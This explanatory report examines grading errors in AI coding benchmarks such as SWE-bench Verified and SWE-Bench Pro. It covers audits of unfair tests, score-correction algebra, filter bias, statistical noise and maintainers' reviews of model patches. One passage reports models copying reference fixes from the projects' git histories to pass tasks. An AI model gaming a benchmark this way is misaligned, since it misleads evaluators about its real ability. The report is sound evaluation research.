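One example comes from Pylint, which includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what type a value should have. For a parameter written `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name:

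`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The description of pylint-4551 never mentions `get_annotation`, a helper that the tests import. If a patch gives the helper another name, or puts the same logic in an existing function, Python raises an import error while loading the test file. None of the tests in that file then run, so the patch fails even if pyreverse now draws the diagram the user asked for. SWE-bench tried to filter out tasks whose tests depend on a missing name, but this one got through, both then and in the manual screening for SWE-bench Verified.

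The description of sympy-18199 leaves out part of the required fix. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, but a user noticed that the function left it out. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 289 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. A short patch can add the missing root.

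The pull request also fixed two other issues and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. For p = 15, the numbers below 15 whose squares leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 15 are 2, 7, 8 and 13, and a patch that only adds the missing zero does not help find them. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description includes only the one about zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

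*PAIChecker* (2026) presents a tool that looks for pull requests that don't match their issue. According to Aggarwal, it found a mismatch in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

A patch can also fail by changing an existing name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the organisation runs the benchmark, says its prompt tells models not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a method as part of a sensible refactoring, and the original tests would fail. The instruction helps preserve names that the existing tests use, but it can't help a model guess a new name that the tests expect, such as `get_annotation`.

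### Three reviewers per task

OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. It recruited 93 developers with Python experience and had them review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled.

Three developers then separately rated every task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 counted as severe, and one severe rating was enough to remove the task. The developers could also remove a task for any other major problem.

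At least one developer gave a severe rating to the description in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. Altogether, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the roughly 540 that remained, keeping as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour.

The 61.1% is a poor estimate of how many tasks had unfair tests, because one mistaken flag is enough to count a task. If each of the three developers had an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly flagging a fair task, 27% of fair tasks would receive at least one severe rating. OpenAI accepted losing good tasks this way to be more confident in the rest.

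OpenAI's reviewers could still miss an overly strict test. To recognise one, a reviewer has to think of a correct fix other than the one the project's developers wrote, and notice that the tests would reject it. That is difficult in an unfamiliar project, and OpenAI did not require reviewers to know the projects beforehand.

### What the reviewers missed

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) made the first estimate of the remaining errors. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid because the description was unclear or the tests were too restrictive.

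If that rate holds for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark has errors, and the figure rises to 10% if the rate also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five submissions solved. Brand and Denain therefore estimate an error rate of 5% to 10%.

OpenAI's audit of February 2026 used more reviewers. The company ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem that one of them reported. They found serious problems in 82 of the 138 tasks:

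| Problem | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce implementation details that the description doesn't state | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 7 | 5.1% |

OpenAI placed pylint-4551 in the first group, which it called "narrow" tests, and sympy-18199 in the second, which it called "wide" tests. In its summary, OpenAI states that all 82 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. In the fuller account, it refers more cautiously to problems in the tests, the description or both, and doesn't explain what was wrong with the remaining seven tasks.

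The 59.4% total covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, though people often quote it as if it described the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, and tasks with unfair tests are much more likely to be in that group. The 82 tasks counted in that total are 16.4% of all 500. If the reviewers judged those tasks correctly, 16.4% is a lower bound, because nobody reviewed the 362 tasks outside the audit. Some of them may have equally strict tests that o3 happened to satisfy.

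OpenAI also described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. "Impossible" is too strong, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the supposedly near-impossible tasks.

### Written requirements in SWE-Bench Pro

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models, designed the benchmark to be harder and closer to professional work. According to the paper, human experts addressed vague descriptions by writing a new problem statement for each task, along with requirements that describe what the code should do without prescribing how to write it.

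Tasks in Pro can also have an interface section that gives names and signatures. This would directly fix the Pylint problem, since the section could name the required function, `get_annotation`. But it works only if the experts notice every detail that the tests depend on. The reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, so there are many details to check.

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks and published the results in July 2026. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 tasks that might be broken. The company then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

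- Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a detail that the description leaves open. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the gold patch before consulting the filter's analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

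OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped Pro from its rankings because it found models copying solutions from the projects' histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

The audit sorted the problems into four categories. Overly strict tests and underspecified descriptions are new names for what OpenAI had called narrow and wide tests. A misleading description points the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.

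Low-coverage tests cause false passes, so OpenAI's 30% overstates how many tasks can reject a correct patch. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents chose it for 4.1% (about 30). Excluding those tasks leaves about 180 (25% of the benchmark) by the engineers' count and about 170 (23%) by the agents'. The two reviews therefore give similar counts of tasks that can reject a correct patch, and they differ mostly on weak tests. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the engineers often gave a task several labels and some tasks with low coverage probably also have a strict test.

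Many of these tasks are still solvable. By the time of the audit, the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, which left about 144 unsolved. At least 170 tasks have unfair tests or descriptions, so the best model must have solved at least 26 of them, even if it also solved every sound task. It could have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the project's code or remembered the original fix.

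Nobody outside OpenAI can check most of these judgements. Ganhotra (2026) criticises the company in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* for publishing its finding about Pro without the labels for individual tasks. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI released all its reviewers' ratings, which later researchers have used to test their own methods.

The missing labels have affected later research. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, removed tasks from Pro only where someone had published evidence about the individual task. It excluded 113 of the 731 tasks. Only one of these exclusions came from OpenAI's audit. The other 112 came from a separate public audit, 109 for problems with the specification and three because the reference patch failed.

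### Reading every task with two models

Both of OpenAI's audits closely examined a preselected part of a benchmark. Aggarwal instead applied one procedure to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests, but not the reference solution or the rest of the project.

The instructions ask the models to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the description, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Would every correct fix that they might reasonably write pass the fail-to-pass tests? To answer, each model goes through these steps:

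1. It lists everything the tests require, such as names, values, the order of results and the wording of messages.
2. It marks each requirement as stated in the description, settled by convention or existing code, or open.
3. For each open requirement, it describes a reasonable fix that would violate it, or explains why there is none.
4. It gives the task a score from 1 to 4. A score of 3 means that the tests insist on one valid result among several, and 4 means that they check how the developer wrote the fix.

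Aggarwal flagged a task only if both models rated it 3 or higher. The rule excludes patches that handle only the literal example in the description, so a test may fairly check closely related inputs.

In one flagged task, a Django form field for choosing a date crashed if someone submitted an enormous year. The description requires only that the field not crash, but the test requires it to return exactly the text "0-0-0". The field already returned whatever the user had submitted for other invalid dates. A patch that did the same for enormous years would stop the crash but fail the test.

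Aggarwal measured the method's accuracy on tasks already known to be good or bad. The bad tasks were SWE-bench tasks with clear descriptions but tests that all three of OpenAI's 2024 reviewers had marked as unfair, and Pro tasks whose tests other researchers had since repaired for being too narrow. The good tasks were ones whose tests all three reviewers had found fair and which nearly every leading submission had solved, with patches that differed from one another.

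On tasks not used to develop the instructions, the two models together flagged 100 of the 112 bad ones (89%) and 4 of the 94 good ones (4%). The four apparent mistakes may be partly right, because in each case both models identified a specific choice that the tests require but the description leaves open, such as the order of a list. Most systems evidently make the expected choice anyway. All the tasks were fairly clear cases, and the method may be less accurate on borderline ones.

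Across the full benchmarks, Aggarwal flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro (35%). The Pro figure is less certain because the study had no known good tasks from Pro to show how often the models wrongly flag tasks there. The models couldn't see the project's code, so they may have treated some details as unspecified when the code would have settled them. OpenAI's agents could read that code, which may be one reason they found fewer such tasks.

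An auditor can also look at how models fail. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that audits a task from its files alone or with records of models attempting it. With the records, the system found more major problems on nearly every benchmark. People checked 25 of the major problems it reported in SWE-bench Verified and confirmed more than 90% of them.

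### Loosening the tests and regrading

If a test is too strict, removing the unfair requirement should allow some of the rejected patches to pass. Aggarwal tried this with 2,186 patches from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The patches were for 108 of the flagged tasks, and all had failed fail-to-pass tests without breaking any pass-to-pass test.

Claude Opus 5.5 received the reference solution and both models' explanations, and loosened only the requirements that the description left open. It could also decline if it thought the tests were fair. It never saw the rejected patches, so it couldn't tailor the tests to them. A loosened set of tests had to meet three conditions:

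- At least one fail-to-pass test still failed on the old code.
- The reference solution passed every test.
- Patches that had solved the original task still solved it.

Claude produced valid loosened tests for 93 of the 108 tasks and declined the other 15. Of the 2,186 rejected patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests. These 1,331 patches came from 86 tasks, or 17% of the benchmark, close to the 16% that OpenAI's engineers had found by reading.

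A weaker test will accept more patches whether or not the original was unfair, so Aggarwal ran a control on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. When the instructions forced Claude to loosen one requirement in each task, 29% of the rejected patches passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches Aggarwal inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered, so the original tests had been right to reject them. When Claude was free to decline, it left the tests for all 79 tasks unchanged.

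The control suggests that some of the 61% are wrong patches that passed a loosened test. One of the models that flagged the tasks also loosened the tests, so its edits were partly based on its own earlier flags. The 61% is therefore best read as an upper limit for the flagged tasks.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often correct patches fail. The 30 submissions each attempted all 500 tasks once, making 15,000 attempts. They solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others, which works out to about 11,200 passes and 3,800 failures. If all 1,331 patches were correct, about a third of the failures were false fails.

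The figure is much lower as a share of correct patches. Adding the 1,331 patches to the 11,200 passes gives about 12,500, and the tests rejected 11% of these. If a fifth of the passes were themselves wrong, as the stricter tests in SWE-ABS suggest, the share would rise to 13%. If many of the 1,331 patches were wrong, the share would fall.

### Why the estimates differ

The three estimates for SWE-bench Verified come from different selections of tasks:

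| Audit | Tasks examined | Judged flawed | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 that five leading submissions failed | 14 (35%) | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not consistently solve | 82 (59%) | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal | All 500 | 117 (23%) | 23% |

Applying Brand and Denain's 35% rate to OpenAI's 138 tasks would give 48 flawed tasks, or about 10% of the benchmark, which matches the top of their range. The two audits therefore differ mainly in their estimates of how many of the difficult tasks are flawed.

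Chance explains part of the gap, since a sample of 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 50%. The number of reviewers may explain more of it, because OpenAI had at least six engineers on every task and so more chances that one of them would think of a valid fix the tests reject. A more lenient standard at Epoch doesn't seem to be the reason, as Brand and Denain deliberately counted doubtful cases as invalid. One task they marked invalid has a description that mentions a failure with negative hours and tests that also check negative minutes. Aggarwal's instructions would probably treat that as a fair test of a related input.

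Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its website, although the same page still gives the 5–10% estimate.

A much lower figure comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Maintainers of three projects reviewed model-written patches, including 31 that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They considered a patch that had failed the tests valid in only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%).

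With 27 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The maintainers also applied a different standard, which was whether they would accept the patch into the project. In the scikit-learn task about the ignored `copy` setting, for example, a patch that makes the setting work is a false fail when judged by the description, but maintainers who planned to retire the setting would probably reject it.

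The systems also differed. METR's patches came from models released between 2024 and late 2025, which still wrote incorrect code for many sound tasks. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, so flawed tasks account for a growing share of their failures. Aggarwal flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved. A false-fail rate measured on older models may therefore be far too low for current ones.

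### Repairing an unfair task

Benchmark makers can remove an unfair task, loosen its tests or add the missing requirement to its description. Removal is the simplest, but OpenAI's screening in 2024 discarded more than two-thirds of the tasks and still missed at least 82 flawed ones.

Loosening a test keeps the task but risks creating false passes. In one Pylint task, Claude replaced a requirement for a particular file path with a test that accepts any absolute path containing the word "pylint". Correct patches that use a different path now pass, but so would a patch that returns `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. The three automatic checks can't catch this because they only confirm that the old code fails and that known solutions pass.

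Adding the requirement to the description leaves the tests as strict as before but can reveal part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines this trade-off for hints taken from reference solutions. In the pyreverse task, telling a model to add `get_annotation` to `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py` means it no longer has to guess the name. But this also reveals which file the developers changed and that they put the logic in a separate helper, which the model would otherwise have to work out.

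For that task, a better repair would be to test the diagram instead of importing the helper. A test that looks for `a : String` in pyreverse's output would accept any patch that does what the user asked, whatever its functions are called. This repair takes more work than editing an import line, because someone has to write a new test and confirm that it fails on the old code.

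## How do filters and grading errors move scores and rankings?

Suppose a benchmark's tests accept 10% of wrong solutions and reject 20% of correct ones. A model that truly solves 80% of the tasks then scores 66%, and one that solves 60% scores 52%. Both scores are too low, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. Filters also move scores by changing which tasks count.

### The score formula

Let s be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, a the chance that a wrong solution passes, and b the chance that a correct solution fails. Correct solutions add s(1 − b) to the score and wrong ones add (1 − s)a, so

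observed score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + s(1 − a − b)

In the example, 10% of wrong solutions pass (a = 0.10) and 20% of correct solutions fail (b = 0.20). Out of 100 tasks, the weaker model solves 60, of which 48 pass, and 4 of its 40 wrong solutions also pass, for a score of 52. The stronger model solves 80 and scores 66, from 64 correct passes and 2 false ones. When both models face the same error rates, grading errors multiply the gap between them by 1 − a − b on average, here 0.7, so the better model still comes out ahead on average if a and b add up to less than 1.

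With these rates, every model's expected score falls between 10% and 80%. The observed score equals the true score at a/(a + b), which is one third here. The errors raise the scores of models below that point and lower the scores of models above it.

The false-pass rates researchers usually publish can't be put directly into this formula, because they are shares of the passing solutions, whereas a is a share of the wrong solutions. For example, SWE-ABS's stricter tests rejected 20% of passing patches, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the stricter tests were always right, 37.8% of that agent's patches were wrong, and 16.6% of all its patches were wrong but had passed, which makes a about 0.44.

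### Working back to the true score

Solving the formula for s gives

s = (observed score − a) / (1 − a − b)

so an observed 66% becomes 0.56/0.70, or 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers, and the same algebra works for grading tests.

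Someone has to estimate a and b first, by checking a sample of solutions by hand, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + s² b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

where p is the observed score, n the number of tasks, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of wrong and correct solutions in the hand-checked sample. For an observed 66% on 500 tasks, with 100 solutions of each kind checked, the corrected score is 80%, give or take 11 points at 95% confidence. If a and b were known exactly, the margin would be 6 points. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from b, because most of this model's solutions are correct, so it would pay to check more correct solutions than wrong ones.

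### When the error rates differ between models

The correction can make a comparison worse if the models have different error rates, which can happen, for example, through contamination. A model that has memorized an unstated parameter name from the original fix will pass a strict test that rejects other correct patches, so its b will be lower.

Suppose model A truly solves 80% of tasks with the rates above, and model B truly solves 75% but has a b of only 0.05 because it has seen the fixes. A scores 66% and B scores about 74%, so the weaker model leads by 8 points. Correcting both scores with A's rates gives 80% for A and 91% for B. B's false lead grows to 11 points because the correction divides the whole difference between the scores by 0.7, including the part that came from memory.

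*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with language models as judges. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of subject knowledge. Depending on the judge, 1 − a − b was 0.09 or 0.18 for Gemma's answers, but 0.38 or 0.53 for Qwen's. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. Those judges were very poor, and test suites should usually do better, which would make the problem smaller because dividing by 0.7 multiplies a mismatch by only 1.4, compared with ten when dividing by 0.1. Fiedler proposes measuring the error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them, but this takes much of the labelling effort that sharing was meant to save.

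### A top score that looks too high

The best model scores 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI considers only about 70% of the tasks sound, so the model must have passed some tasks that OpenAI considers broken. It may have guessed or remembered what an unfair test requires, or passed tests too weak to reject an incomplete fix. The reviewers may also have called some sound tasks broken.

The share of broken tasks is therefore not an estimate of b, but the top score puts an upper limit on false fails. A model that passes 80.3% of tasks fails 19.7%, so at most 19.7% of its attempts can be correct solutions that the tests rejected.

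### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Datacurve, the startup behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, published direct estimates of both kinds of error in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem. Datacurve estimated false passes at 8.5% and false fails at 24% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% on DeepSWE.

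The 8.5% and 24% figures are almost certainly shares of all trials, although VentureBeat's wording, that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time, suggests that they are a and b. If the tests had misjudged 8.5% of wrong solutions and 24% of correct ones, the overall error rate would lie between those two figures. VentureBeat reports 32%, which is about their sum.

The difference matters for the formula. If half of all trials passed, for example, 41.5% were correct and passed, and another 24% were correct but failed. With 65.5% correct in total, b is 37% and a is 25%, so gaps between models would shrink to 39% of their true size. Both a and b change with the pass rate, but b can't be lower than 24%.

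These estimates are uncertain. The 900 trials cover only 30 tasks, and ten models will often fail the same task for the same reason. If every attempt at a task got the same verdict, the trials would be no more informative than 30 independent ones, and the true value behind the 24% estimate could be anywhere from about 9% to 39%. The 24% also can't apply to the model that later scored 80.3%, since at most 19.7% of its results could be false fails. The judge can make mistakes, and Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result, but it published its tasks and the models' attempts so others can check them.

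The audit also found that some models copied existing fixes far more often than others. SWE-Bench Pro's containers held each project's full history, including the fix. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 looked up the fix there in more than 12% of their reviewed attempts, which accounted for about 18% and 25% of their passes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this, and Gemini models did it about 1% of the time. A copied fix works, so the tests are right to accept it, but it doesn't show that the model could have written it. If 18% of a model's passes are copied, only about 49 points of a 60% score come from its own work. Because the rate of copying differs between models, applying the same correction to every score would not fix the problem.

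Datacurve also points out that models' scores spread over 70 points on DeepSWE, compared with 30 on SWE-Bench Pro. Grading errors compress gaps, but they can't explain all of the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. If grading errors on SWE-Bench Pro explained that whole drop, all of its passes there would have to be false. A simpler explanation is that DeepSWE is harder, since its reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 on SWE-Bench Pro.

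### Which tasks survive the filters

Even with perfect grading, a score describes only the kind of task that gets through the filters. SWE-bench Verified is a good example because reviewers estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer who knows the project. Brand and Denain compare those estimates with the number of lines that the reference solution changes:

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
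|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

The time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But the small number of changed lines confirms that most of the tasks are small, even though OpenAI kept as many of the longer ones as it could.

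Brand and Denain trace this to the filters. A pull request that resolves an issue and comes with its own tests is likely to fix a small, isolated bug, and the manual screening then removed issues without a clear scope. They cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests. Checks for flaky tests probably narrow the selection further by removing code whose results depend on timing or a network. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small, clearly described and repeatable bugs, but weaker evidence that it can design a new feature from a vague request.

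The choice of language also narrows what benchmarks cover. Cao and colleagues counted 409 code benchmarks that include Python, 229 that include Java and 160 that include C++. Filters are only part of the reason, since benchmark makers usually choose languages before filtering.

The programming language of the tasks can change which model scores highest. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate 3,920 tasks in 20 programming languages. On the Python tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 42.3% and Claude Opus 4 scored 40.3%, a difference small enough that it could be chance. On the tasks in Racket, a much less common language, o4-mini scored 45.4% and Claude Opus 4 scored 68.9%. A benchmark with only Python tasks would not have shown this gap of more than 23 points.

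### Filters that depend on a model's results

Benchmark makers often remove tasks that are too easy, and they need some way to decide which ones those are. Chou and colleagues had a fairly weak model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt each task ten times, and dropped any task that it solved every time. This removed 25.1% of the Python tasks. They then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, discard tasks whose tests didn't match the description. To look for bias, they tracked five models' scores on a sample that started with 3,600 tasks in six languages:

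| Model | Before filtering | After removing easy tasks | After removing mismatched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

Removing the easy tasks cut every score by 18 to 23 points and moved o3 ahead of DeepSeek-V3, so o3 must have solved fewer of the removed tasks. This would be expected if models from the same family find the same tasks easy, because filtering with one model would then remove more of the tasks that its own family does well on. But one swap is weak evidence, and DeepSeek-V3 had led by only 0.7 points.

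There is little sign that DeepSeek-R1 favoured itself when it ran the filter, although its score gained the most points. Removing tasks that every model fails would multiply all the scores by the same factor, so higher scores would gain more points. The five scores rose by between 22% and 29%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose by 26%.

The difficulty filter also makes scores in different languages hard to compare. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is weak in less common languages, so it failed many easy tasks there and the filter kept them. Claude Opus 4 scored 80.3% on the Elixir tasks and 40.3% on the Python tasks. Chou and colleagues suggest the filter is a likely reason that top models score so much higher in such languages.

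Auditing only the tasks that one model fails can also bias a ranking in that model's favor. Suppose models A and B each solve 70 of 100 tasks. An auditor examines the 30 that A failed and removes 10 that have unfair tests, including 6 that B solved. A now has 70 of 90 (78%), while B has 64 of 90 (71%). Tasks whose tests unfairly rejected B's solution stay in if A passed them, and so do tasks that A passed with a wrong solution. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which covered only tasks that o3 often failed, would have this effect if someone used it to clean the benchmark.

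Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in their audit of SWE-Gym by examining all 2,265 usable tasks without showing the judging models how often each task had been solved. They confirmed that a test was too strict only if a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but failed the test. They confirmed this for 1,091 tasks (48%), although only one of the two model families agreed on 128 of those.

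### Chance in the choice of tasks

A different set of equally good tasks would have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool, which gives a score s on n tasks a standard error of

√(s(1 − s)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The real uncertainty may be larger because the tasks aren't independent. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, and a model that knows Django well will do better on all of those tasks. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

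Running the models again reduces only the error that comes from their own randomness. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models attempted 100 tasks five times each, and the repeated runs barely changed their scores. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks.

Two models that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores. If the models are about equally good and disagree on d of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √d/n. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates the smallest gap that such a comparison can detect. Even if every disagreement favours the same model, a standard exact test needs at least six disagreements, because five would all favour one model by chance 6% of the time. The minimum gap is therefore 6/n, or 1.2 percentage points on 500 tasks and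 5.3 on 113. Models usually disagree in both directions, so the gap normally has to be larger.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to the top 30 entries for SWE-bench Verified. The results of neighbouring entries typically differed on 61 tasks, so a gap has to be about 3 points to stand out from chance. The typical gap was one task, or 0.2 points, and the test could not tell apart the entries in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. Among all 435 possible pairs, it could tell apart 194, but only 41 after correcting for the number of comparisons.

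Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that the published counts can't separate any two of the top five models on SWE-Milestone or on SlopCodeBench. Even SWE-Bench Pro, with 731 tasks, may be too small to separate close results. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), further training raised a model's result on it from 439 solved tasks to 474, but the 95% interval for the gain is −0.2 to 9.7 points. The interval was calculated as if the two runs were separate samples, and a task-by-task comparison would probably have narrowed it.

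Grading errors make small differences between models even harder to detect, because they shrink the gap in scores without shrinking the noise by as much. The number of tasks needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so if errors shrink the gap to 0.7 times its true size, a benchmark needs about twice as many tasks to detect the same true difference.

Flawed tasks can also have a disproportionate influence on a ranking. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten entries all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their order depends entirely on the other 164. Aggarwal classed as unfair 5% of the tasks that nearly every leading system solves and 85% of those that none solves. If those rates also hold for the 285 and the 51, about 60 of the 117 flagged tasks are among the 164. More than a third of the tasks that decide the order of the top ten would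 then have tests that can reject a correct patch.

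## Would the people who maintain the code accept it?

Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests and were written by models released up to late 2025. This estimate accounts for maintainers also rejecting some good human work. Some of the models' rejected patches had bugs that the tests missed, while others worked but were badly written.

### METR's maintainer study

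In March 2026, METR published the main evidence on this question. It recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the grading tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

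The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would a real pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR deleted leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Both choices helped the models. The projects' automated checks don't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests.

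Reviewers don't always agree, so METR also submitted 47 fixes that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with patches accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, but maintainers accepted their patches on only about 21%, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. Adjusting for the baseline narrows the gap to 24.2 points. Maintainers accepted about 37% of the model patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR warns against treating this as a direct comparison of models and people, because the human patches were final versions that had usually been through rounds of feedback.

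The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 17 and 30 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of their projects' own fixes, in which case both the 68% and the adjusted gap are too high.

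Part of the gap comes from patches that were nearly ready to merge. When METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, about two-thirds of its original size.

### Faulty behaviour and poor quality

METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, and some broke other code in the project. Both kinds are false passes that better tests could in principle catch. A third group had problems with code quality, such as needless length or ignoring the project's conventions. Those patches passed the tests correctly, because the code did what it should.

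The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 tasks, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that had passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's passed but the code was poor quality.

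The three strongest models were almost tied on the tests, with 60 passes for Claude Opus 4, 61 for GPT-5 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers saw clearer differences in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly by producing better-written code, and GPT-5's code was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

These results don't show that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after getting comments. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The study also covers only one benchmark and one way of running the models.

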